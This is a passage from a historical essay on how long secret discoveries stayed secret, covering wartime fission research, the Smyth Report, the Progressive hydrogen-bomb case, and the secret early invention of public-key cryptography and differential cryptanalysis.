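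By chance, the figure of 3 millibarns did appear in a German physics journal in 1942. Kurt Diebner, who administered the project for the army, printed it in a table of neutron data and mistakenly credited it to Bothe. It was only Heisenberg's old estimate, and nothing suggests that it revived interest in graphite. Colleagues who knew Bothe's real result had no reason to trust the figure, so its publication is weak evidence of what a signed paper by Fermi would have done.

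Popp and de Klerk argue that the scientific case for rejecting carbon was not compelling and that the decision delayed the project by two years. They cite a 1947 letter in which a former Siemens manager told Heisenberg that the company could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time. Park and colleagues suspect that he meant a treatment that would have left the boron in. Popp and de Klerk also describe how the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck tried to test carbon in spring 1940 using frozen carbon dioxide. He asked for all the uranium available and received 185 kilograms, which was too little.

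Both groups of historians cite a 1980 analysis by the reactor physicist Lothar Koester. Popp and de Klerk conclude from it that German physicists could have gone ahead with graphite despite Bothe's high value, if they had used more of it. Park and colleagues conclude that such a reactor would have been too much larger than the one in Chicago to be practical. The two readings are compatible, because the reactor could have been physically possible and still out of the question for Germany, which lacked coke for its steel.

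Popp and de Klerk have since changed their minds. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (2026), they and Reed call Bothe's measurement "absolutely correct" and heavy water the right choice. This is too generous, because Bothe was right about his graphite but wrong about carbon in general. They also date the army's choice of heavy water to May 1940, eight months before the experiment they say it was based on. If that date is right, Bothe only confirmed a decision already made, and Fermi's value would have had to reach Berlin within weeks to influence it. But Bothe was still recommending further work on carbon in June 1940, and Popp and de Klerk had earlier noted that no document records the decision.

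Publishing the value would probably have sent German physicists looking for boron a few months sooner, and might have kept graphite under discussion for longer, but it is hard to see how it would have given Germany a reactor. It could have made more difference in Britain, where the French physicists who favoured heavy water arrived as refugees in 1940. Weart writes that the British followed their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. Pegram wanted Britain's side to win, but his decision to keep the value out of print withheld it from British readers too.

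### Turner's idea

More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. The rare form that can, uranium-235, is chemically identical to it, so the two are extremely difficult to separate. Louis Turner's *Letter to Leo Szilard* of 27 May (1940) enclosed a draft for the *Physical Review* about getting atomic energy from the common form. Turner pointed out that uranium-238 would absorb neutrons in a reactor and change by steps into a new element, later named plutonium, which he expected to undergo fission. Chemists can separate one element from another far more easily than two forms of the same element, so a reactor would open a second route to a bomb. Weart says Turner had not realised this. Turner considered his idea wild speculation, and asked Szilard whether he should withhold it.

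Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying an official policy that did not yet exist. Turner asked the journal to delay his paper. Less than three weeks later, before Gregory Breit's committee had begun to control publication, the same journal printed McMillan and Abelson's letter from Berkeley. They reported a new element, number 93, and inferred that it decays into a very long-lived element 94. Bohr and John Wheeler had published a theory of fission in 1939, and Popp and colleagues argue that anyone who knew that theory could have inferred that element 94 would behave much like uranium-235.

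In the summer of 1940, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close collaborator of Heisenberg, worked out from Bohr and Wheeler's theory that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, useful both as fuel and as an explosive. He wrongly identified it as element 93, which decays too quickly. McMillan and Abelson's published letter from Berkeley reached Berlin in July or August, and its measurement corrected his mistake by showing German physicists that they should be thinking about element 94. Turner's withheld reasoning would have told von Weizsäcker little that he had not already worked out.

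In Britain, Egon Bretscher and Norman Feather at Cambridge also reached the idea in 1940. In August 1941, Fritz Houtermans, who worked in Germany outside the official project, outlined a reactor for making the new element. Because so many people could take the same step from the same published theory, the simple model of rediscovery predicts that the secret would last months. It lasted two or three against Germany. Weart thinks Turner's paper could have been an essential clue for the Germans. The paper might have saved them a few weeks.

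The German physicists made almost no use of the idea. According to Popp and colleagues, the army's report of February 1942 calls element 94 promising in its introduction and conclusion, but the technical chapters, which draw on about 140 secret reports, describe no work on it. Before there were reactors, physicists needed a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, to make and study even a trace of the element. In 1939 there were nine cyclotrons in the United States, two each in Britain and Japan, and one in Denmark. Germany had only a very small accelerator in Bonn and finished its first proper cyclotron in 1944. When the armaments minister Albert Speer offered in June 1942 to have large ones built, Heisenberg declined, citing a lack of experience.

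Popp and de Klerk suspect that the German scientists deliberately avoided results that might interest politicians in a bomb. The historian Mark Walker argues that the scientists did what they could with the resources they had. Some had not even absorbed the published research. In August 1945, British officers secretly recorded ten interned German scientists discussing the news of Hiroshima. Otto Hahn and many of the others were still talking about element 93.

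After the Berkeley letter appeared, Szilard (1940) wrote on 12 July to Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, that if the new element turned out to undergo fission with slow neutrons, it would be highly advisable to keep that secret. In spring 1941, Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley established that it does, and more readily than uranium-235. This was a measurement, like Fermi's, but German physicists could not repeat it. They could assemble a sphere of graphite in Heidelberg, but they had no means of producing a sample of the new element. A measurement that depends on rare equipment is much easier to keep secret than one that depends on a common material, and this one stayed secret from Germany until the end of the war.

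### Weart's list of secrets

No single discovery showed how to build an atomic bomb. Weart makes this point with a list of published and unpublished findings, which the table below condenses. The labels for the kind of finding are approximate, since physicists often needed both an experiment and an argument.

| Finding | Kind | Where physicists reached it | Published at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
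| Neutrons can split uranium (1938) | Measurement | Germany, Sweden, Denmark | Yes |
| Fission releases two or three neutrons (1939) | Measurement | United States, France | Yes |
| Uranium-235 is the form that fissions (1939) | Idea | United States | Yes |
| A reactor will work with a suitable moderator (1939–40) | Idea | United States, France, Germany, Soviet Union | No |
| Carbon is a suitable moderator (1940) | Measurement | United States | No |
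| A reactor will make a new fissionable element (1940) | Idea | United States, Germany, Britain | No |
| Enough uranium-235 for a bomb can be isolated (1940) | Idea | Britain | No |

Building a bomb required several of these findings. The first three were already in every good physics library when American physicists began withholding papers in earnest. German physicists independently made two of the four unpublished findings and lacked the graphite to use a third.

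The last finding in the table, by contrast, was an argument that a uranium bomb was feasible. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, made it in a memorandum in spring 1940. They apparently needed only a few days, and nobody had asked them to do it. The British government set up a committee in response. American scientists did not grasp the point until the summer of 1941, even though some of them had access to the committee's meetings.

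Popp and colleagues consider the lack of anything comparable in Germany the greatest obstacle to a German bomb. Heisenberg gave the subject about half a page in a 42-page report on reactors. He had evidently never calculated the quantity of material needed before Hiroshima, because he did it so badly when he tried afterward. Many of the German physicists had studied under the same teachers as Frisch and Peierls, so they were capable of the calculation. The formula for rediscovery assumes that people are looking for the answer, and hardly anyone in Germany was looking for this one.

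Publishing the memorandum would probably have done more damage than publishing any of the other withheld findings, because it would have given a German official a reason to pay for better graphite and a reactor. He would still have needed the graphite after reading Fermi's value for carbon, and he would have needed the reactor before he could use Turner's paper.

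## Does silence give a secret away, and does partial release work better?

By 1942 American physicists were censoring themselves so thoroughly that the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without a neutron striking them, so he had good reason to check foreign journals for work that followed up his own, even though the German invasion had since forced him to train as an air force engineer. According to *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (1990), a letter to *Physics Today* by the physicist Abraham Pais, Flerov found no mention of fission in recent journals from the United States, Britain or Germany. He concluded that scientists there were hiding something, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to work on the uranium problem too.

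### Reading the gap

Fission was such a popular subject in 1939 that chance cannot explain the gap. But the physicists might have left it for radar and other war work, as many had, with nothing to hide. A reader can judge which is more likely from the rest of the journal. If papers on every kind of nuclear physics have disappeared, the physicists may be busy with other work, but if papers on neighbouring subjects still appear and only fission is missing, somebody is probably holding it back.

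Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives an idea of how much difference this makes:

Odds of secret work after seeing the gap = odds before × P(gap if secret work) / P(gap if other war work)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts with odds of 1 to 4, or 20 percent, that foreign physicists are secretly working on fission. If a gap in publications across all of nuclear physics is twice as likely when they are doing that as when they are doing other war work, seeing one raises the odds to 1 to 2, or 33 percent. If a gap in fission alone is twenty times as likely, seeing one raises the odds to 5 to 1, or 83 percent. Selective secrecy can therefore be easier to detect than a general shutdown, because readers can tell what is missing from the papers that still appear.

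Accounts differ on which papers Flerov noticed were missing. Pais mentions only those on fission, but according to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books, Flerov noticed that American journals contained no new papers on nuclear physics. If the review is right, his inference, though correct, was less well supported than it now appears.

The gap suggested to Flerov that other countries thought fission worth hiding, but it gave him no measurement or method, and it could not show that a bomb would work, which nobody yet knew. A single missing paper would have given him even less. When Fermi kept his carbon measurement out of print in spring 1940, other papers on fission were still coming out, and a foreign reader could not have known that one was missing.

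Reporters can also notice that scientists have stopped talking. On 5 May 1940 the *New York Times* ran a front-page article by William Laurence on uranium research at Columbia. Laurence wrote that scientists were reluctant to discuss the subject because of what it might mean for the war. The historian Serhii Plokhy, in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, traces the start of the Soviet nuclear project to this article. George Vernadsky, who taught Russian history at Yale, mailed it to his father Vladimir, a mineralogist in the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Vladimir lobbied the Academy, and by the end of July it had a Commission on the Uranium Problem.

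The scientists' reticence may have had little to do with this. Laurence also described the Columbia experiments and reported that German scientists had orders to drop all other research for uranium, which was alarming enough by itself. Even so, the commission's head still thought in April 1941 that practical use of atomic energy was more or less distant, and the German invasion that June stopped the work.

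### Flerov's letter and the spies' reports

Flerov had already written to Sergei Kaftanov, the State Defence Committee's representative for science, and complained to Stalin that these letters "are simply being passed over in silence". He warned that if the West developed a bomb, there would be no time to decide who was to blame for abandoning the Soviet work. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter addressed to him.

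Soviet intelligence already had better evidence. The British committee set up after the Frisch–Peierls memorandum had concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and a Soviet agent got its report to Moscow by October. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb, says that Moscow did nothing with the report because the German army was approaching the city and a weapon that was years away could not help. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, also suspected a trap because the material from his British agents seemed too good.

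According to a review of Holloway's book, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, Beria was the first to draw Stalin's attention to the American and British plans, in early 1942. Information about German work on a bomb reached Stalin by another route. On 28 September 1942 the State Committee of Defence (1942) ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume its uranium research and report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible.

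It is hard to say which of these things changed Soviet policy. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb and later became an assistant to its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, told *Moscow News* in 1989 that the cause was not yet clear, though he thought Flerov's letter may have played some role. In Golovin's account, Stalin called in four academicians in November 1942, asked them how serious his information about an atomic bomb was, and then decided to start a project. But the order to resume research had come more than a month earlier, so Golovin may have misdated the meeting, or Stalin may have been deciding how far to go.

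Espionage probably mattered more than Flerov's letter, because it supplied a reasoned case that a bomb was possible. His observation that fission papers had disappeared from the journals could still have been a useful check on the spies' reports, since a foreign government trying to mislead Beria could forge a report much more easily than it could keep those papers out of the journals of three countries. There is no sign that Beria used the journals this way.

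The resumed project stayed small at first. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that it employed perhaps 1,000 people in early 1945, and that in May Kurchatov and Beria asked for only about 400 more at Kurchatov's laboratory. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee and, according to Physics Today, turned the research into a high-priority industrial effort. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in some way. Stalin had responded much more strongly to proof that a bomb could be made than to the missing papers or the stolen reports.

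### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, a general account of how it had built the bomb. It is known as the Smyth Report after its author, the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth found it curious that both the people who wanted to release the most information and those who wanted to release the least had supported the idea. The first group thought citizens could not judge what atomic weapons meant for politics without knowing the basic facts. The second thought complete secrecy was hopeless because so many people had worked on the project, and that an official account would limit what everyone else could disclose.

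General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, wrote in his foreword to the *Smyth Report* (1945) that the book contained all the scientific information the government could release without harming national security. He told readers not to ask anyone connected with the project for more, and warned that unauthorised disclosure carried severe penalties under the Espionage Act. Physicists leaving the project could therefore repeat only what was in the book.

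Smyth first wrote a fairly complete draft, on the understanding that he would cut it later. His superiors then gave him written criteria, and Richard Tolman, an adviser to Groves, checked the final draft against them paragraph by paragraph. One criterion allowed information that competent scientists already knew or could deduce once they knew the project had succeeded. Another allowed whatever a group of fifteen scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

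The fifteen-scientist rule is an early test for independent rediscovery. In the simple model, a finding that one such group would reach in a year stays secret for a year on average, or three months if four groups are looking, so hiding it would gain very little. The same reasoning favoured withholding work that outsiders could not easily repeat. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes a letter in which Smyth explains that Groves wanted to exclude the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, because the average scientist could not do such work without supplies he could not get. The Smyth Report also omitted the weapon's design and nearly all the numerical constants, but it kept the basic nuclear physics.

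These rules distorted the history. It gave only two paragraphs to the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, which had used a fifth of the project's resources. For years afterwards, chemists and metallurgists wrote Smyth angry letters about being left out. Groves had foreseen part of the problem and had Smyth add more names to the text. According to Wellerstein, he feared that people who felt they had received too little credit would seek it after the war and reveal secrets by doing so.

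Smyth thought events had proved that an official account could restrain unofficial ones. His report was less effective at restraining people who had never worked on the bomb. A letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly describes how physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had spent the war on radar and sonar, held seminars to understand the physics behind the report and turned their notes into a book. They submitted it in 1946. Although nobody formally censored them, security concerns delayed publication until 1948, and they agreed to drop one especially sensitive topic.

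Critics at the time objected that Groves was guarding the wrong things. He worried about details and thought anyone could learn the general picture from newspapers. The critics thought the general picture was the valuable part, because another country that knew which approaches had worked could find the details for itself. According to the review in The New York Review of Books, Soviet scientists did use the report, together with secret information, to choose among the possibilities.

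The Soviet Union probably gained little from the report. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb two months before the report came out, and Holloway notes that the Soviet project pursued every path anyway. Smyth doubted that either publications or spying mattered much compared with knowing the basic principles and being certain of success. The critics' objection is stronger for a country that had no spy at Los Alamos and lacked the resources to try every path.

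### The sentence that disappeared

The Army printed only about 1,000 copies of the first edition of Smyth's report. Before Princeton University Press published its edition in September 1945, someone removed a sentence mentioning that an unexpected problem had almost prevented the Hanford plant from operating. The sentence had not given the underlying data, which Smyth still listed in 1962 among the major secrets his report had kept.

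A Russian translation soon appeared, and it circulated widely enough for Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn to read it in a labour camp and lecture on it to other prisoners. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist, examined the translation in 1948 and found that it generally followed the Princeton edition but contained the missing sentence word for word. He concluded that at least one Soviet technical expert had studied the report closely, and that the United States had to regard the information as compromised.

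Soviet readers clearly noticed the sentence, but it is less certain that its removal drew their attention to it. The British edition of 1945 kept it, as did an official American reprint in 1947. The translators must have used more than one version, but they may have compared them as a routine editorial check rather than to look for cuts. Either way, they could then see exactly which sentence American officials regretted, whereas Flerov had identified only a subject. People can also draw attention to a secret by announcing that they have one, a risk that came up again in 2026 with a withheld result in quantum codebreaking.

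### Restricted Data

In 1946 Congress gave a firmer basis to the limits that Groves's foreword had warned about. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed that August, created a legal category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, and using that material to generate power, except what officials have specifically released. Tolman had applied a similar presumption to Smyth's draft, where every paragraph needed a reason to stay in, and Congress extended it to everybody. The House of Representatives also raised the maximum penalty for misusing the data to death or life imprisonment.

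Such information is born secret, so the Act covers it even when someone who has never worked for the government rediscovers it independently. But the Act could not stop a physicist in Moscow from publishing. It also raised a constitutional question, because American courts are very reluctant to let the government block publication in advance.

### The *Progressive* case

The only court test of this power came in 1979. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article that purported to reveal the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, the activist who wrote it, had no security clearance and wanted to show that secrecy was stifling public debate about nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy learned of the draft, said it contained Restricted Data, and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued. In March, Judge Robert Warren granted a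 preliminary injunction, an order that barred publication while the case went on.

Morland and the magazine argued that he had pieced the article together from public sources and interviews, and that anybody else could do the same. The government replied that some of the content was not public, and that joining scattered public facts can create information that the law protects. Warren accepted that the article contained important concepts that were not public. He did not consider it a guide for amateurs, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He weighed the damage that a mistaken injunction would do to press freedom against the risk that mistakenly refusing one could contribute to nuclear war.

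When the government sued to stop publication of an outsider's article about the hydrogen bomb, it helped confirm what it wanted to hide. Most readers could not have told whether the article was right, and weapons experts might have ignored it in public. Instead, senior officials swore that printing it would do serious harm. The publicity also led more people to try to work out the secret.

One of those people was Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents about nuclear weapons. He wrote his own version in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day because the letter had made public much of what the injunction was protecting. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue, after the injunction had delayed it by about six months.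 The court of appeals never ruled, so it is still unsettled whether the Constitution allows the government to use the Act to stop a private citizen from publishing.

### How much can a reader do with the principles?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi questioned the importance that both sides in the *Progressive* case gave to the written explanation. They interviewed American weapons designers, who described relying on judgement that they had acquired over years of work with experienced colleagues and that documents and computer programs did not fully contain. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that published principles therefore reveal less than they seem to. If designers stopped work for so long that nobody trained successors, later scientists would have to reinvent part of the craft, even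 with the documents.

Part of their evidence is that later nuclear programmes were not much faster than the first, although they had far more information. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's detailed description in June 1945 but did not test a bomb until August 1949, though Kurchatov had originally promised one for 1947. The Soviet crash programme took about as long to reach a test as the Manhattan Project had. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but the 1946 Act cut Britain off from American information, and Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952.

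The Soviet delay is weaker evidence than it looks. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium, and that the war had killed 26 or 27 million of its people and devastated its industry. Kurchatov's colleagues also had to check everything in Fuchs's description because they could not be sure it was reliable, and even a team with all the right skills would have had to do that. The British case gives clearer evidence because Britain had people with direct experience, though it too had to build its plants after the war.

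The main reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi is that a capable country can develop the missing skills. The Soviet Union had built a strong community of physicists in the 1920s and 1930s. Smyth pointed out that the United States never officially released any information on the hydrogen bomb, yet the Soviet Union still succeeded in making one very quickly. According to The New York Review of Books, the information Fuchs had passed on about the bomb was misleading, and Holloway found no evidence of later leaks.

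An American experiment also supports the reply. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified literature. By 1967 they had produced a design that experts judged credible. They didn't have to make the fissile material or build the device, so the experiment did not test manufacturing skills.

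The need for tacit knowledge thus seems to have delayed capable states without stopping them. A state with strong physics and heavy industry can work out most of the published principles itself, while a small group that knows the principles still lacks the factories and practical skill to apply them. A general account is probably most useful to a country in between, which could build a weapon but might otherwise waste years on the wrong approach. Warren had this sort of country in mind when he stopped Morland's article.

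## How long did secret discoveries in cryptography stay secret?

Outsiders took very different lengths of time to rediscover two secret results in cryptography from the 1970s. Rediscovery ought to be quick in this field because a mathematician who hears the principle of a new cipher, unlike a bomb designer, can sometimes write down a working method the same evening. Academics took between two and six years to catch up with British government mathematicians on public-key cryptography, a way to exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret. But they took about sixteen years to rediscover differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers that a team at IBM had kept to itself.

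### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

A traditional cipher uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message. The two sides have to share the key in advance, and they can't send it over a line that somebody may be tapping. In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, the science writer Simon Singh describes banks sending vetted dispatch riders across the country with keys in padlocked briefcases, and the US government shipping keys by the ton. The work grows quickly with the size of the network. If every pair among 1,000 users needs its own key, somebody has to deliver 499,500 of them.

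In a public-key system, the recipient makes two keys and publishes one. Singh compares the published key to an open padlock that anyone can pick up at a post office. Alice can lock a box with Bob's padlock, but only Bob has the key that opens it, and he never sends that key to anyone.

James Ellis thought of encryption without a shared secret while working at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, in the branch that protects the government's own communications. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone in the 1960s, including him, thought it obvious that secure communication needed a shared secret, so nobody had reason to look for an alternative. He changed his mind after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone. It described a scheme in which the recipient of a phone call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it. The recipient needs no key because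 he added the noise himself and knows what to subtract. One night in bed, Ellis asked himself whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and within a few minutes he had proved that it could.

Ellis's proof uses three enormous look-up tables, which an eavesdropper may also have. The recipient picks a secret random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender uses that result and the message to find an entry in the second table, and sends the entry back. The recipient looks up this entry and the secret number in the third table, which gives the message. The eavesdropper sees both transmissions but can't work backwards through the first table to the secret number. Nobody could build such tables. Ellis's secret report of January 1970, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, shows that a solution exists in theory, but not that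 anyone could devise a practical one.

In *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*, Clifford Cocks (2008) writes that GCHQ's chief mathematician had no objection to the idea in principle but couldn't see how to use it. Mathematicians and engineers studied it from 1970 to 1973 without useful results. Cocks solved the problem in November 1973, within six weeks of joining GCHQ. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he explains that a colleague described the problem to him in purely mathematical terms and that he didn't realise how many people had already failed. He had been studying number theory, so he thought of factorising. In his solution, the recipient multiplies two large primes and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires the two primes, which are very hard to recover.

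Malcolm Williamson, a childhood friend of Cocks who also worked at GCHQ, proposed a different scheme in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). That autumn he thought of a simpler one. Both sides know a number *x*. One chooses a secret number *a* and sends *x*ᵃ, and the other chooses *b* and sends *x*ᵇ. (The arithmetic takes place in a finite number system, where it is hard to work back from *x*ᵃ to *a*.) Each then raises the number received to their own secret power:

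(*x*ᵇ)ᵃ = (*x*ᵃ)ᵇ

Both now hold the same number and can use it as a key.

### What GCHQ did with the idea

GCHQ shared its discovery of public-key encryption with allied intelligence agencies and seriously considered building a system. Its engineers preferred Williamson's method. They also worried about authentication, because anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, so the recipient can't tell who sent it. Officials debated whether to patent the discovery. Cocks told Chalkdust that they eventually decided the system would cost too much. It was meant to save money on delivering keys, but in the 1970s public-key encryption would have needed special hardware and still been very slow.

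Williamson worried more about the mathematics than the hardware. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976), he estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key, and that special equipment could be much faster. But he had come to doubt the whole theory because he could not prove that his method was secure, which was one reason he took so long to write the note. He left one choice of numbers to "someone who knows more number theory than myself" and regretted that he couldn't follow a new paper on the complexity of computation. In *Going to war over prime numbers* (1999), the journalist Duncan Campbell points out that an academic in the same position could have asked the best mathematicians anywhere in the world.

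The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the British did not see their invention as a solution to the problem of managing keys. Ellis's account contradicts this, because it begins with the armed forces' trouble managing huge quantities of keys. Schneier's claim that they never thought of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, is better supported. Signatures would have addressed GCHQ's worry about authentication.

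### Rediscovery and disclosure

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography in a paper that had no working example. Ellis remarked that they had reached the point where he started in 1969, though Cocks said the paper showed him a solution to the authentication problem. *New Directions in Cryptography*, their second paper, appeared that November and contained the same simpler method that Williamson had written up only in August. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT issued a report on essentially the same system as Cocks's, now called RSA after their initials. Cocks found out when he read about it in *Scientific American*.

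Hellman's student Ralph Merkle had devised an early public-key scheme based on puzzles. In October 1977 he and Hellman presented another family of schemes, which Ellis says nobody in the closed community had anticipated. The schemes turned out to be weak, and Shamir broke the basic version by 1982.

By then the only thing GCHQ was still keeping secret was that it had made the discovery first. It nearly announced this in 1987, but according to Singh, the row over *Spycatcher* made officials cautious again. Cocks announced it at a conference in December 1997, about a month after Ellis died. Cocks was due to speak there about newer work on the subject and expected people to ask whether he had been involved in the early versions.

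GCHQ published its evidence on the web as retyped papers and declined to provide the originals. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, told Campbell that historians needed authentic documents to be sure nobody had altered the wording or the dates. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography* reports that GCHQ later released Ellis's two papers of 1970. Better evidence for Cocks and Williamson comes from Cryptolog (1986), a secret internal magazine of the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart. In a review of Merkle's doctoral thesis, an NSA employee corrects Merkle's claim to have developed the first public-key system and credits Ellis, Cocks and Williamson. The reviewer was writing for colleagues eleven years before the announcement, and had no public reputation to improve.

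### Differential cryptanalysis and the Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM for a way to encrypt the data that cash machines send to a central computer. The resulting cipher became the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The government published the complete algorithm, so anyone could examine or build it, but IBM did not publish the reasons for the design.

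DES encrypts a message 64 bits at a time, in sixteen rounds, using a 56-bit key. Each round mixes in some of the key and passes the result through eight small look-up tables called S-boxes. Without the S-boxes the cipher would be trivial to break, so its security depends heavily on their contents, which look arbitrary.

In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker obtains the encryptions of two messages that differ in a way he has chosen. DES mixes the same key bits into both messages, which leaves the difference unchanged, so he can follow it without knowing the key. The S-boxes do change the difference, but some changes are more common than others. For one input difference, a particular S-box produces the same output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs, whereas an even spread over the 16 output differences would give 2. The attacker predicts a likely path for the difference through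 the rounds and gets many pairs encrypted. The few that seem to have followed the path give him information about the key.

Don Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains how the IBM team, of which he was a member, defended DES by making every such path improbable. The best one in the published attack has a chance of about 1 in 234 of holding over two rounds. It has to hold over twelve, so the attacker needs that luck six times in a row:

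234⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages

Differential cryptanalysis of DES requires a machine that holds the secret key to encrypt more than 10¹⁵ bytes of text chosen by the attacker, in eight-byte messages. At a million messages a second, this would take five years. Diffie and Hellman had estimated that a $20 million machine could try every DES key in about a day. Differential cryptanalysis was therefore never a practical threat to DES, but it was a serious threat to ciphers whose designers had not prepared for it.

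### Why IBM kept quiet

IBM's team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the "T attack". Coppersmith writes that, after discussions with the NSA, it was decided not to explain the design of DES, because doing so would reveal a technique that was powerful against many ciphers and so weaken the United States' advantage over other countries. The S-boxes, which defended DES against the attack, had to be public because anyone who used DES needed them, so only the reasons for their design could stay secret.

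Outsiders could see that the reasons were missing, much as Flerov had noticed the missing papers on fission. Many suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the government read messages. Coppersmith wrote his paper partly to show that IBM had been hiding a strength. He had helped design the S-boxes and admits to strong opinions, but independent work supports his account. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Shamir (1993) found in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that almost any change to the structure of DES makes it much weaker against the attack. Designers who had never heard of the attack would have been very unlikely to arrive at such a structure by chance.

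Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, began studying differential cryptanalysis with Biham in 1988, and they published it from 1990. In their preface, they write that IBM's team had to keep the attack secret for 18 years. Counted from 1974, that period ended in about 1992, when Coppersmith told them what the IBM team had known. The attack therefore stayed hidden for about 16 years, and IBM's knowledge of it for about 18.

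Biham and Shamir also asked Coppersmith whether this was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known. He refused to answer and repeated that he believed DES was still viable. Either answer would have helped a codebreaker, because "no" would have revealed that a better attack existed and "yes" would have shown the limit of what IBM had known.

Shortly before Coppersmith's 1994 paper, the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, which needs about a tenth as much text and lets the attacker use whatever messages pass through the machine. Coppersmith describes a design rule that would have made DES more resistant to this attack and writes that, as far as he remembers, it was not among IBM's criteria. The IBM team therefore probably didn't know about linear cryptanalysis, but it may have known something else, and the NSA may have known more than IBM.

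### Why did one secret last longer?

| Finding | Secret discovery | Publication by outsiders | Time hidden | Secret discovery disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years | 1997 |
| Encryption based on factorising | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | 1997 |
| Key exchange | Williamson, autumn 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | About 2 years | 1997 |
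| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, from 1990 | About 16 years | About 1992 |

The number of outside researchers doesn't explain why differential cryptanalysis stayed secret longer than public-key cryptography. Cocks recalls that very few people outside government worked on cryptography when he made his discovery. The open field grew after 1976, despite official attempts to review its papers, and Biham and Shamir describe an extensive literature on attacking DES. If the size of the field had determined how long each discovery stayed secret, differential cryptanalysis should have come out sooner.

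Demand explains more, because businesses were starting to connect their computers and the cost of delivering keys was an obstacle for all of them. Diffie and Hellman faced much the same problem as Ellis. After they announced that a solution should exist, the team at MIT took about a year to find a practical one, whereas GCHQ had taken nearly four years after Ellis's proof. We can't tell from one comparison how much difference the larger audience made, since Cocks needed only an evening once somebody put the problem to him in the right way. But the comparison fits Wiener's view that knowing an answer exists is a large part of finding it.

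People wanted to break DES too, and they had the whole cipher to study. In 1976 Hellman, Merkle, Diffie and several colleagues worked out some of IBM's design rules by examining the S-boxes. They could see that the S-boxes were not random, but they couldn't tell which attack IBM had meant to stop. Because DES resisted differential cryptanalysis so well, someone who tried a crude version of the attack on it would have seen little sign that the method could work.

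Researchers made faster progress when they had weaker ciphers to study. One was FEAL, a fast cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Biham and Shamir say it prompted the first version of their attack. Bert den Boer broke a four-round version of FEAL in 1988 using some of the same ideas. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without revealing how it worked, and in 1990 Sean Murphy published the method in an attack on FEAL. Several people came close to the secret within about two years, and their useful clues came from public products whose designers didn't know the secret.

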